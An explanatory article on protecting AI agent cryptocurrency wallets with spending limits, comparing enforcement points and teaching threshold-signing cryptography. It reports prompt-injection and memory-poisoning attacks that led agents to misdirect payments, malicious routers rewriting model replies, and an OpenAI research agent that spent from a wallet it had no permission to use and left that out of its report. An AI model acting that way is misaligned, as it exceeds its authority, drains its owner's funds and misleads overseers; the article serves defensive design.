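# Enforcing spending limits on AI agent wallets through threshold signing

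## Keys, signatures and the risk of giving an agent a wallet

An AI agent is a language model run by a program called the agent runtime, which supplies the model's inputs and carries out the actions specified in its output. An agent wallet is a cryptocurrency account and its signing software, which the agent can use to pay without a person making each payment. Threshold signing is a cryptographic method that divides the power to approve those payments among several machines. Builders can use it to enforce spending limits that the agent cannot lift.

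Cryptocurrencies depend on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger kept by many independent computers, called nodes. Each node stores a copy and updates it by the same rules. Ethereum is one of the largest blockchains, and it runs programs as well as recording payments.

Suppose an agent gathers market data for a small company and buys it from a seller that charges 2 USDC per request. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for one US dollar, so the price stays at about two dollars. The agent requests the data, receives a price and an address, pays, and gets the data. x402 is an open standard for internet payments of this kind. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes practical attacks that leave either the seller unpaid or the buyer without the service. If the company pays for one request and gets nothing, it loses only 2 USDC, so a payment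 of the wrong size or to the wrong party is a much greater risk.

### What the agent needs in order to pay

The company's wallet software first generates a private key, a random number 64 hexadecimal characters long. It uses the private key to compute a public key, and the public key to compute an address, which works like an account number. The computation can't be reversed, so the company can publish its address without revealing the private key. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, says "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". The company's money is an entry in the ledger, and the private key lets the company change that entry.

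A wallet authorizes a payment by signing it. A digital signature is a value that software computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature without seeing the private key. The signature is valid only for that message, so if somebody changes the amount from 2 to 2,000 after the wallet has signed, the check fails.

The message in this case is a transaction, a signed instruction to the network. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* explains that only a transaction can change anything on the blockchain and that an account must sign every one. The agent's transaction goes to the USDC contract rather than to the seller, because the contract keeps the table of who owns how many tokens. USDC is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. The transaction sends zero ether (Ethereum's own currency),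 and a separate data field holds the instruction to move 2,000,000 units to the seller, because the contract counts in millionths of a USDC. A reviewer who looks only at the recipient and amount fields will see neither the seller nor the 2 USDC.

Each transaction also carries the account nonce, which counts the transactions the account has already sent. If the wallet has sent 41, its next transaction has nonce 41, and the network will execute only one transaction from that account with that number. A seller who broadcasts the same signed payment twice is therefore paid only once. However, if the agent wrongly concludes that its payment failed and signs a new one with nonce 42, the nonce does not prevent the seller from being paid twice, because the second payment is a different transaction.

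Tokens can also leave a wallet through a token approval. For example, a seller that prefers to collect its own fees could have the agent sign one approval that lets the seller's contract take up to 60 USDC. The contract then takes 2 USDC at a time with no further signature from the wallet. The approval itself moves no money, so a rule that checks only what leaves the wallet today will let it pass. Many applications ask for an unlimited approval to spare the user repeated transactions. In one group of simulated attacks in *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026), the misled agent grants an unlimited approval, and the attacker empties the wallet only after the session ends.

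### What the network checks

Nodes run a short list of checks before they accept a transaction. Avalanche's *Transaction Lifecycle*, which documents a similar procedure on another blockchain, lists the main ones: the signature matches the sender's key, the balance covers the payment and the fee, the nonce is the expected one, and the format is correct. Nodes cannot check whether the owner meant to pay or whether the recipient is really a data seller. The signature is the only evidence of permission, since the balance and nonce are facts about the ledger. A signed transfer of 2,000 USDC to a thief therefore passes the same checks as one of 2 USDC to the seller.

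On Ethereum, a transaction typically enters a block after about 12 seconds, and the network treats that block as final after about 12.8 minutes, according to Cyfrin Updraft's *The lifecycle of a transaction*. Before the transaction enters a block, the sender can try to replace it by signing another with the same nonce and a higher fee. Once the block is final, only an attack on the network itself, at a cost of many billions of dollars, could undo the transaction. There is no chargeback, although the issuer of USDC can freeze tokens at an address and a recipient may choose to send money back. The payer controls neither, and a thief can swap the USDC for another token before anyone reacts.

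*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares a blockchain private key with the credentials agents use for ordinary web services. An owner can restrict the credential for a weather service to a few functions and revoke it later, and a mistaken call does little harm. A blockchain private key is a bearer asset, so anyone who has a copy controls everything in the account.

### Four ways to a bad payment

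A person could review every payment before it goes out, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in November 2026. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects this safeguard to disappear, arguing that an agent that needs approval for each purchase only speeds up the checkout. That is hard to dispute for an agent that buys data all day at 2 USDC a time. But without the person's review, whatever the agent requests goes straight to signature.

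Prompt injection is the best-known source of bad requests. An attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or the data seller's reply. The model receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's text as one stream of words, with no hard boundary between them. In May 2026 an attacker posted a Morse code message on X that got two linked AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to send 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of the funds later came back, according to Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack*.

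Current models resist most such attempts. The best measurement comes from *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026). Uchibeke ran a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into sending money where it should not, then replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In the settings that permitted only certain recipients, and with nothing checking the model's requests, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.18%. Five of the models never did. Of the 140 failures, 112 came from a single trick, a message with a forged record that made the recipient appear to have already passed verification.

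Uchibeke also ran the attacks with a fixed program between the model and the payment tool. The program checked each recipient against an allowlist of the only recipients the agent may pay. None of 69,297 runs then paid a forbidden recipient, while 25,370 runs made payments that the rules allowed. Uchibeke's company makes this kind of check. The attackers wrote their messages for one live agent rather than for each of the 14 models, so an attacker who targets a particular model might succeed more often than 0.18% of the time. Even a low success rate puts the wallet at risk, because an attacker can easily try again and a single success can take the whole balance.

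An allowlist doesn't prevent manipulation of an agent's choices among permitted sellers. Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested a shopping agent on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed mandates to record what the user approved. Hidden text changed the agent's ranking of products in every trial. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, but the signatures wouldn't protect a newer model's choice of product either, because they only protect the execution of a purchase.

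Attacks through corrupted memory work more slowly. Many agents store notes on past conversations and read them back later, so a false note can take effect long after an attacker plants it. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested this attack on ElizaOS, a framework whose bots together managed over $25 million. They planted a false record through the chat service Discord, and the agent then redirected transfers that users requested on X. On the strongest model they tested, ordinary prompt injection almost never worked, while false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Those models date from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about today's. Memory poisoning has continued, though, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists it among four ways that research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

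Shaw Walters, the creator of ElizaOS, replied that administrators can require authentication before an agent pays. Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* reprints Patlan's answer that authentication does not address this attack, because the false memory takes effect only when the rightful owner requests a transfer, and then changes where the money goes.

Agents also go wrong without an attacker. Grigera Naón (2026) recounts in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that on 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model, assigned to update a crypto trading app, failed to get free tokens for testing and spent from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. Ofonagoro (2026) adds in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that the model left the spending out of its report.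 This may be the more useful detail for anyone designing controls, because it means the agent's own account can't serve as a record of what it spent. A costlier error came in February 2026, when an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger on X tokens that SetMyClaw's *An AI Agent Just Sent $250K to a Stranger on X* values at $250,000. Its maker blamed a crash, after which the agent restarted with no record of its wallet balance.

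A thief who has the agent's credentials does not need to deceive the model. Many agents reach their model through a router, an intermediary service that passes requests to one or more model providers and can read everything in them. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes an experiment that exposed planted credentials to 428 routers, 28 paid and 400 free. Seventeen routers used a planted cloud credential, and one emptied an Ethereum account whose private key had passed through it. Nine rewrote the model's replies so that the agent would run a command or install software chosen by the attacker. The agent runtime cannot detect the change, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the runtime executes the altered version.

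Credentials can also leak through the tools and services an agent uses. Tools inherit the privileges of the agent that calls them, and *MalTool* (2026) lists searching the agent's configuration file for passwords and keys as one behaviour of malicious tools. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) examines a trading service that a language model had recommended, although the service required callers to send it their private key, which no legitimate service does.

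### Why a rule inside the agent fails

The simplest remedy is to put a spending limit in the agent's instructions, such as a rule never to pay more than 5 USDC for a data request. The model will usually comply, but the rule is only part of the text it processes, and other text can outweigh it. Patlan and colleagues tested a prompt that required explicit confirmation from the user before any payment. Such prompts made ordinary injection attacks much less effective, but agents with false memories often made the payments anyway.

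Enforcing the limit in code is a real improvement. A few lines in the agent runtime can refuse any amount above 5, and no message to the model can change the result of that comparison. Uchibeke's result of zero came from a check of this type. The check works even when the model has been misled, as long as the machine running it has not been compromised.

The check does not protect against a compromised machine. If the private key is on the same computer, an intruder can delete the check, call the signing function directly or, more simply, copy the key and sign transactions elsewhere. Nodes will accept those transactions because the 5 USDC limit is not recorded on the ledger. Even without an intruder, an agent with permission to edit files and run commands could in principle bypass the check. Ghosh's design puts a guard in front of the signing key, but its guarantees exclude any deployment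 in which the agent itself holds the key.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safeguards inside the model will prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and that security has to come from the surrounding system. For a wallet, this means moving both the key and the check on transactions off the agent's machine. Moving them to one other machine helps, but anyone who breaks into that machine then controls both. Custody designs such as the one in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) therefore spread the power to approve transactions over several parties. Each party consults its own policy, the written rules on which transactions may go ahead, before contributing to an approval.

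Threshold signing splits the private key into shares and gives each one to a separate signer, so that no machine can sign alone. Each signer checks the proposed transaction against the spending policy before contributing to the signature. If enough signers refuse, the rest cannot produce a valid signature, and the payment cannot happen.

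## Choosing where the spending rule is enforced

Threshold signers are one of five places where a builder can enforce a spending limit. The others are the agent runtime, a service between the agent and the signing software, a single signer in a secure enclave, and a smart-contract account. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor. The machine's operator should be unable to read the enclave's memory, and others can verify its code remotely. A smart-contract account is a wallet that runs as a program on the blockchain and can apply its own rules when a transaction executes. Moving the rule from the agent towards the blockchain generally makes it harder to bypass, but the check then has less information about what a payment is for.

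In a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, Alqithami classifies agents by their authority over a wallet. Some agents only read blockchain data, and others draft transactions for a person to sign. Under "delegated execution", an agent pays within a limited role that a smart-contract account enforces. Under "autonomous signing", it pays through an enclave or threshold signers. In the last category, groups of agents share control. Alqithami ranks autonomous signing as riskier than delegated execution, which seems doubtful for a wallet with tight limits. If threshold signers restrict an agent to payments of 5 USDC to ten sellers, it has no more authority than an agent with the same limits in a contract. The two wallets differ in what enforces the limit and in what an attacker must break to get past it.

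### The agent runtime

A check in the agent runtime can use the owner's instructions, the seller's reply and the list of data the agent has already bought, so it can block a second payment for the same file. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase documents a spending budget for its x402 software in *Client configuration*. The software reserves the amount of each payment before sending it, and keeps the reservation if the outcome is unclear. If the agent wrongly concludes that a payment failed and sends another, both count against the budget.

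Such a budget may cover only one running copy of the agent, in which case ten copies with a daily budget of 50 USDC each can spend 500 USDC a day. *Managing agent spend*, a guide to MPP, another machine-payment protocol, warns that MPP's client setting caps each charge rather than the total, and recommends a limit on the key itself to cover several processes. Base's *Call a paid service* gives similar advice to builders on Base, a blockchain that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Anyone who controls the agent's machine can also remove the budget check.

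### A service in front of the signer

A builder can put the check in a separate service that holds the only credential for the signer. The agent sends its request to the service, which forwards it to the signer only if it passes. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes such a service in front of a hardware key. The service compares each request with a list of tools and argument types that the operator registered beforehand, and counts signatures against a session quota.

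The service can use any data the builder connects to it, such as the company's order database or the spending history of all its agents. But an intruder who takes over this one machine can bypass the spending rule, because the signer will sign whatever the machine forwards. Turnkey, a wallet infrastructure company, rightly argues that rules enforced outside the hardware that protects the keys are open to manipulation and misconfiguration, though it has a commercial interest because it sells enforcement inside that hardware.

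Circle, the company that issues USDC, offers agent wallets whose key is split into two shares, neither of which the agent can access. Circle's *Custom policies* describes the wallet's spending limits as checks on requests that go through Circle, so Circle enforces the limits as a service in front of the signers. A seller that already has a token approval can collect its money without going through Circle, in which case the limits aren't checked.

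### A single signer in a secure enclave

An enclave can hold the key and check requests against the spending rule in the same protected memory. Turnkey's *Agentic wallets* describes a system in which the owner creates a credential for the agent, which has no permissions until the owner writes a policy. The agent sends a signing request with that credential. A program inside the enclave compares the recipient, contract, function, blockchain and amount with the policy, and the enclave then signs or refuses.

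Coinbase also keeps its customers' keys in an enclave. Coinbase's *Security* describes one with no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no way for an administrator to log in. Its policy engine rejects any request that matches no rule. Because the enclave is isolated, an intruder on the surrounding computer cannot copy the key or delete this check. But without storage, the enclave must get the day's spending total from outside, so a daily limit is reliable only if that record is.

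A hardware flaw or stolen administrator credentials can defeat the enclave. IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes design patterns for institutions, advises against enclaves where attackers may have physical access or be able to exploit side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. The design around the enclave can also expose the wallet's private key. In the reference design in MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), the agent authenticates its requests with a key whose holder can also ask the enclave to export the wallet's private key. Unless the policy forbids exports, a thief with the agent's key can take the wallet's key and sign transactions elsewhere without limits.

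### Several threshold signers

With threshold signers, an attacker who takes over one machine still cannot sign. Fireblocks, a custody company, sells a version of this design. According to Fireblocks' *How automated signing and approvals work*, the customer runs one signer in an enclave and Fireblocks runs two more. Fireblocks checks each request against the customer's policy. The customer's signer then collects the request and can pass it to a callback handler, a program containing the customer's own checks. In that case, the signer contributes to the signature only if the program approves.

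The callback handler is optional, and without one the customer's signer approves every request it receives. A customer who skips it relies on a single check run by Fireblocks, even though the key is split into three shares. IPTF describes a general design with the same weakness, in which one policy engine validates each request before releasing it to the signers. IPTF warns that a compromised or misconfigured engine can obtain signatures for requests that break the rules. Splitting the key in such a design still protects the key, but to protect the rule as well, the signers whose shares are necessary have to run the check themselves. Alqithami similarly notes that when a policy service holds a share, its policy is only advisory if the other holders can sign without it.

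A reviewer should check how many machines an attacker must control to sign, and separately how many they must control to get a forbidden payment approved, since the second number is often one.

### A smart-contract account

In a smart-contract account, every node on the network applies the rule when the transaction executes. An attacker who takes over all the company's signing machines still can't exceed the limit unless they also hold a key that can change it or find a bug in the contract.

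OpenZeppelin's *Policies* documents a contract that limits spending from accounts on Stellar, a blockchain used mainly for payments. The contract adds up transfers of one token over a rolling period, such as a day, and rejects any transfer that would take the total over the limit. It also rejects every call other than a transfer, so a misled agent can't get around the limit with a token approval. The contract stores at most 815 transfers per period. An agent that spends 2 USDC every 100 seconds would reach that number before a one-day period ended, and its next payment would fail even if the limit were far above the 1,630 USDC it had spent.

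A contract can use balances and earlier transfers as they stand when the transaction executes, whereas a signer checks beforehand. Ghosh's design uses this by adding conditions that the wallet contract enforces. The contract cannot read the agent's task, the seller's reply or anything else outside the ledger unless someone writes it into the transaction.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, also counts token approvals as a way to delegate spending. The company keeps its money in its own account and approves the agent's address for up to 60 USDC. This needs no special wallet, but an ordinary approval has no daily reset, and it has no list of permitted recipients, so a thief with the agent's key can take all 60 USDC at once.

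### What the company gains outside the runtime

Once the rule is enforced outside the runtime, a misled agent can request a bad payment but cannot skip the check. Fireblocks designed its payment agent this way. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* explains that the agent's code does not cap single payments or total spending, because Fireblocks enforces both limits when it signs. Fireblocks' *x402 Agent* adds that these limits hold even if an attacker takes over the agent's machine or steals its access credential. The attacker could still spend whatever the policy allows, so Fireblocks recommends a dedicated wallet with a small balance.

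One policy can also cover every agent. A company may have one agent that buys data, another that pays suppliers and a third that a contractor built in a different framework. Setting a limit in each runtime would mean writing and testing three pieces of code and keeping them consistent. Coinbase lets a customer set one policy for all the accounts in a project, and Fireblocks applies the same rules to agents as to staff who use its console. A company using a single policy can replace the model or the framework without changing the limit.

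### The signer does not know what the payment is for

A signer receives a recipient, an amount and a contract call, but not the agent's task. It can't distinguish 25 purchases of the same data file at 2 USDC each from purchases of 25 different files at that price. In both cases, each payment is under the cap and goes to a permitted seller.

Some of the agreed terms never reach the ledger either. With x402, the agent often signs an authorization instead of sending a transaction itself. This message lets another party, usually a facilitator that verifies and settles payments for the seller, submit the transfer to the USDC contract. The buyer and seller may have agreed on an order and a particular facilitator, but the contract enforces only what is in the signed message. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the authority gap. The paper works out which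 terms survive in 12 ways of authorizing a payment, and all 31,800 trials on local copies of deployed contracts matched this analysis. In a sample of 26,653 USDC authorizations on Base, 98.7% had gone through a route open to anyone who held the signature. The money would still reach the signed recipient, but the buyer had no control over who submitted the payment.

You et al. show that the wallet can tie a payment to its order by putting a commitment to the order's terms in the authorization's nonce. The commitment is a short value computed from the terms, so it changes if anyone alters them. A signer that receives the order with the request could recompute the value and refuse to sign if the two values differ. Tying the payment to one facilitator is harder and can require a separate contract to receive the money.

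The company can also give the signer information from a source the agent cannot alter. For example, a Fireblocks callback handler could check the company's accounts for an unpaid invoice with the same amount and address as the requested payment. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* describes a stricter version, in which the operator registers a fingerprint of the exact document to be signed before the agent reads any outside material. That would suit a monthly payment to a known supplier, but it cannot work when the agent learns the price only during the task.

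### Refusals, delay and frozen funds

A check with little context will refuse some legitimate payments, such as one to a new data seller that isn't on the allowlist, or one to a seller that has raised its price from 2 USDC to 6 when the cap is 5. Circle counts a token approval at its full amount, so a 60 USDC approval uses up most of the default monthly limit of 100 USDC, even if the seller has collected only 2. Technical faults also cause refusals. For example, a request fails if a Fireblocks callback handler does not respond within 30 seconds. This is the safe way to fail, but the agent needs instructions for what to do next, or it may keep retrying.

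Signing through another machine also takes time. The makers publish figures for their own products, but these are not from independent tests. Turnkey reports less than 100 milliseconds for its enclave, and Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* reports that signing typically takes less than 200. MetaMask puts threshold signing with five signers at 4 to 5 seconds, but Lit Protocol's *Now Live* reported less than one second for a threshold network, so the method need not take several seconds. Even a 5-second delay matters little to an agent buying data on Ethereum, where the wait to enter a block is typically longer, but it could matter a great deal to a trader whose price lasts only a moment.

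For busy wallets, the number of payments per second may be the tighter constraint. Fireblocks recommends one customer signer, on a single processor core, for every 2.5 transactions per second. At that rate, one signer handles 9,000 transactions an hour, far more than a data buyer needs. IPTF notes that several signers cost more to run and monitor than a single hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys.

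An operator with a required key share can stop payments that the owner wants to make. Coinbase and Circle both screen transfers against sanctions lists and block matches before they reach the blockchain. An operator could also freeze the money by mistake, during a dispute or because it went bankrupt. IPTF calls this "the core residual risk" of threshold custody. A single-enclave provider has the same power, since it can refuse every request.

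An operator may also close the service. Lit Protocol's *Naga Network Sunset & Lit v3 Transition* announced that the company's threshold network would stop on 25 March 2026 and close completely on 1 April. The replacement service was also due to launch in production on 1 April, which left wallet owners little time to move.

IPTF recommends an exit path that does not depend on the operator. This can be a contract that releases the money to the owner after a waiting period, or a transaction, signed in advance, that sends the money to an address the owner controls. The pre-signed transaction suits a wallet that rarely pays, because each ordinary transaction uses up an account nonce. The agent's next payment can therefore make the prepared exit invalid, and the signers would have to prepare another.

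### Threshold signers compared with smart-contract accounts

Threshold signers work on any blockchain that accepts their type of signature, because the network receives one ordinary signature. A smart-contract account needs a blockchain that can run suitable programs, and the company has to set up its rules on each blockchain it uses. The contract also adds to the fee for each payment, since nodes charge for running it. Threshold signing leaves the fee unchanged because the extra computation happens on the signing machines. Some providers shield small users from this difference in fees. Circle, for example, pays transaction fees up to a cap.

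Spending rules in a smart contract are usually public. A thief can read that the limit is 5 USDC and ask for 4.99, and a competitor can read the list of suppliers. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, warns that on-chain controls can be rigid, expensive and "too public for institutional policies". A payment from threshold signers looks like one from an ordinary wallet, so an observer can't tell that a policy exists.

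The same secrecy makes outside audit harder. Anyone can inspect a contract and confirm that it applied the limit to every payment. With threshold signers, an auditor depends on the operator's logs. But those logs can include refused requests, which may be the first sign of an attack. When a contract refuses a transaction, by contrast, the network undoes everything the transaction did, including any event the contract emitted for auditors.

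If the agent's key is stolen, recovery is easier with a contract. The thief can spend only within the contract's limits, and the owner can replace the key without moving the money to a new address. A threshold group can also replace its shares and keep its address, but a thief who already has enough shares to sign can take everything unless the owner moves the money first. For contracts that require several signatures, OpenZeppelin warns that the required number does not change when an administrator adds or removes signers. If five of five must approve and the administrator removes two, nobody can pay. If three of three must approve and the administrator adds two, any three of the five can now pay, and the contract gives no warning.

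### The case for a hybrid and the case for one enclave

Gong argues that caps, approved recipients, time limits and the power to revoke access should sit as close to the wallet as possible, where they hold even if the rest of the system misbehaves. Software with access to the context should judge purpose, such as whether a permitted supplier is the right one for the task. This seems the best general arrangement because the two kinds of check fail differently. A language model that reviews purchases may notice that an agent is buying the same file for the twenty-fifth time, and if an attacker fools the model, the cap still limits the loss.

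Several products already combine layers. Crossmint describes a smart-contract account with two keys. The agent's key sits in an enclave and works only within the contract's limits, while the owner's key can stop the agent or withdraw the money, even if the enclave's operator refuses to sign. Catena's *Binding Policy to Money* describes checks on the agent, in the application and in a Turnkey enclave, with contract rules as a further layer. More layers mean more rules to keep consistent. If staff add a supplier to one list but not another, the supplier does not get paid.

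The argument for a single enclave is that most wallets do not need more. MetaMask considered threshold signing for this purpose and judged the extra delay and complexity unnecessary. Coinbase advertises that its customers have no key shares to coordinate, and opening an account is free and requires no business verification. The strongest evidence may be that Lit Protocol, which had built its service on threshold signing, replaced it with enclaves and a simpler interface. The company described the easier experience for developers as the biggest change. Complexity is also a security risk, because a small team is more likely to misconfigure five signers than one policy.

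One enclave still leaves the whole wallet dependent on one hardware maker and usually one operator. Enclaves and threshold signing can be combined, as in Fireblocks' product, where the customer's key share sits inside an enclave. Threshold signing is worth its extra overhead when the balance is large enough that no single company or machine should be able to lose it, and when the signers are independent, since three signers under one administrator's password add little protection.

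The table applies these considerations to three users.

| User | Where to enforce the limit | How to start | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with 100 dollars | A hosted wallet from a provider such as Coinbase or Circle | Permit a few known recipients. Lower Circle's default limit of 100 USDC a month, which equals the whole balance. Circle confirms policy changes by email, so keep the agent out of that inbox. | The agent can waste money up to the limit, and the provider can block payments. |
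| Company paying suppliers | Threshold signers, with one signer that the company runs and connects to its invoices | Permit only supplier addresses that staff have confirmed. Require a person's approval above a set amount. Arrange an exit path before depositing money. | A false invoice or a wrong address in the company's own records will pass the check. |
| Trading fund | A single enclave for a small trading balance and threshold signers for the reserve, with contract rules where prices can change before execution | Permit only named exchange contracts and functions. Require a separate risk service to approve large trades, as Turnkey suggests. | The agent can lose the trading balance through bad trades that the policy allows. |

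## Splitting the key so that no signer can sign alone

In a t-of-n group, n signers each hold a key share, and any t of them can sign together without the whole key being on one machine. Each signer uses its key share to compute a signature share for one particular message. A coordinator carries messages between the signers and adds up the signature shares.

Real private keys can have up to 78 digits, so the examples below use small numbers. They use arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 30 becomes 7. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 12, because 2·12 = 24, which becomes 1.

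### Shamir secret sharing

Shamir secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, splits a key using the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the private key is 7 and any two of three signers should be able to sign. The software picks a random slope, say 5, and forms the line 7 + 5x. Signer 1 receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 12. Signer 2 receives 17 and signer 3 receives 22. The key is the value at x = 0, which no signer receives.

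One share reveals nothing about the key. Signer 1 knows that the line passes through 12 at x = 1, but each of the 23 possible keys has exactly one slope that fits this point.

Two signers can find the key by multiplying each share by a public weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which signers take part. For signers 1 and 3, signer 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), which is 13 modulo 23, and signer 3's is 1/(1 − 3), which is 11. Their shares are 12 and 22, so the sum is 13·12 + 11·22 = 398. Dividing by 23 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the key. For a higher threshold, the software uses a curve instead of a line. A 3-of-5 group needs a quadratic, because three points determine a quadratic.

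If a machine computed this sum to sign a payment, it would hold the whole key and could copy it. The signers therefore have to apply the weights as part of computing the signature.

### A Schnorr signature from two shares

A Schnorr signature makes this easy. The wallet first picks a secret random number k, called a signing nonce, which has nothing to do with the account nonce that counts transactions. It multiplies a fixed point G on an elliptic curve by k to get a public point R. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from R to k, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. The public key is G multiplied by the private key x in the same way. The wallet then hashes R, the public key and the message into a number c, the challenge, and computes

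z = k + c·x

The signature is R and z. Anyone can check it by testing whether z·G equals R plus c times the public key.

The formula only adds secrets and multiplies them by public numbers, so each signer can compute its own part. Suppose signer 1 chooses the nonce 4, signer 3 chooses the nonce 9, and the challenge is 6. Signer 1's signature share is 4 + 6·13·12, which is 20 modulo 23. Signer 3's is 9 + 6·11·22, which is 12 modulo 23. The two shares sum to 32, which is 9 modulo 23. A single wallet with the whole key 7 and the nonce 4 + 9 = 13 would have computed 13 + 6·7 = 55, which is also 9 modulo 23. The signatures are identical, and neither signer has seen the key or the other's share of it.

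The nonce hides the key share, so a signer must never use it twice. If signer 1 used the nonce 4 again with a challenge of 7, its signature share would be 15. Subtracting the earlier 20 gives −5, or 18 modulo 23, which is 13·12. The weight 13 is public, so anyone who saw both signature shares could work out the key share, 12.

Single-key software often derives the nonce from the key and the message so that it doesn't need good random numbers. This is dangerous when a group signs together. *Building MPC Wallets* (Lindell, 2023) describes an attacker who controls one signer, has the group sign the same message twice, and changes that signer's nonce the second time. The honest signer repeats its nonce but the challenge changes, so the attacker can compute the key.

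### FROST, round by round

FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold) extends this arithmetic to groups in which some signers may be malicious. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify it in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol*.

In round 1, each signer generates two secret nonces, a hiding nonce d and a binding nonce e. It makes each one by hashing 32 fresh random bytes together with its key share, as a precaution against a faulty random number generator. The signer keeps d and e and sends the coordinator the points D = d·G and E = e·G, called commitments.

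In round 2, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. The signer confirms that its own commitments are on the list and rejects any malformed point. In an agent wallet, it also checks the transaction against the policy at this stage. It then computes a binding factor ρ for each participant by hashing the public key, the message, the whole list and that participant's number. All the signers get the same results, so they all compute the same R by adding up D + ρ·E for every participant. Hashing R, the public key and the message gives the challenge c. A signer with key share s and weight λ then returns

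z = d + ρ·e + c·λ·s

and deletes both nonces. The coordinator adds up these signature shares and checks the result against the public key. If the check fails, the coordinator can test each share separately to find the faulty signer.

The binding factor stops an attack that worked on earlier schemes, where each signer used one nonce. An attacker who controlled one signer could open many signing sessions at once. After seeing the honest signers' commitments, the attacker chose its own so that the challenges in those sessions added up to the challenge for a payment nobody had approved. Adding up an honest signer's replies then gave the attacker the missing signature share. In FROST, any change to the message or the commitments changes the binding factor ρ, and with it the combined nonce d + ρ·e, so the attacker cannot plan the sum in advance.

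Multiplying a single nonce by ρ would not be enough, because the attacker could divide each reply by ρ, leaving a nonce whose commitment it had known from the start. With two nonces, division cannot remove ρ from both terms.

FROST remains unforgeable even if an attacker controls the coordinator and t − 1 signers. The coordinator can still block payments, and it chooses which signers take part. If one signer in a 2-of-3 group refuses, the coordinator can start again with the other two.

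FROST can produce signatures that ordinary Ed25519 software accepts. Ed25519 is a common Schnorr-type standard used by Solana and Stellar. Bitcoin's older address types and ordinary Ethereum accounts use a different method, ECDSA. In *Honest-Majority Threshold ECDSA with Batch Generation of Key-Independent Presignatures*, Katz and Urban call ECDSA by far the most common method in cryptocurrency custody.

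### Why ECDSA is harder

ECDSA also begins with a secret nonce k and the point R = k·G. It takes a public number r from R's horizontal coordinate and computes

s = (h + r·x) / k

where h is the hash of the message and x is the private key. The group has to divide by a nonce that no signer knows and multiply the result by a key that no signer knows. Dividing separately doesn't work. The inverses of 4 and 9 modulo 23 are 6 and 18, which sum to 1, while the inverse of 4 + 9 = 13 is 16. The signers can't assemble k first either, because anyone who knows k can compute the private key from the finished signature.

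Most protocols do the division with a random mask. The signers jointly choose a number γ that none of them knows, and publish γ·(h + r·x) and γ·k. Dividing the first by the second cancels γ and leaves s. For example, working modulo 23, let the key x be 7, the nonce k be 13, the mask γ be 5, h = 4 and r = 8. Then h + r·x is 60, which reduces to 14. The group publishes 14·5 = 1 and 13·5 = 19, and 1/19 is 17, the same result as the unmasked division 14/13. Without γ, neither published number reveals the nonce or the key.

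The signers still have to multiply secrets. If signer 1 holds parts γ₁ and k₁, and signer 3 holds γ₃ and k₃, then γ·k includes the terms γ₁·k₃ and γ₃·k₁, which each combine secrets from two machines. The same happens with γ·x. The main families of threshold ECDSA differ in how they compute these terms.

### Multiplying with Paillier encryption or oblivious transfer

Paillier encryption lets anyone add to an encrypted number, or multiply it by a number they know, without decrypting it. Suppose signer 1 holds 5 and signer 3 holds 6. Signer 1 encrypts 5 and sends it to signer 3, who multiplies the encrypted number by 6, adds a random 10 and sends the result back. Signer 1 decrypts it to get 40, which is 17 modulo 23, and signer 3 keeps the 10. Subtracting 10 from 17 gives 7, which is 5 × 6 modulo 23, and neither signer has learned the other's number.

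Paillier encryption works with much larger numbers than ECDSA does. zkSecurity's *Why threshold ECDSA is trickier than it looks* explains that this could let a dishonest signer encrypt an oversized number and read another signer's key share from the reply. Signers therefore attach zero-knowledge proofs, which show that an encrypted number is in the permitted range without revealing it. These proofs take a lot of computation, and a protocol or program that omits one can expose the key.

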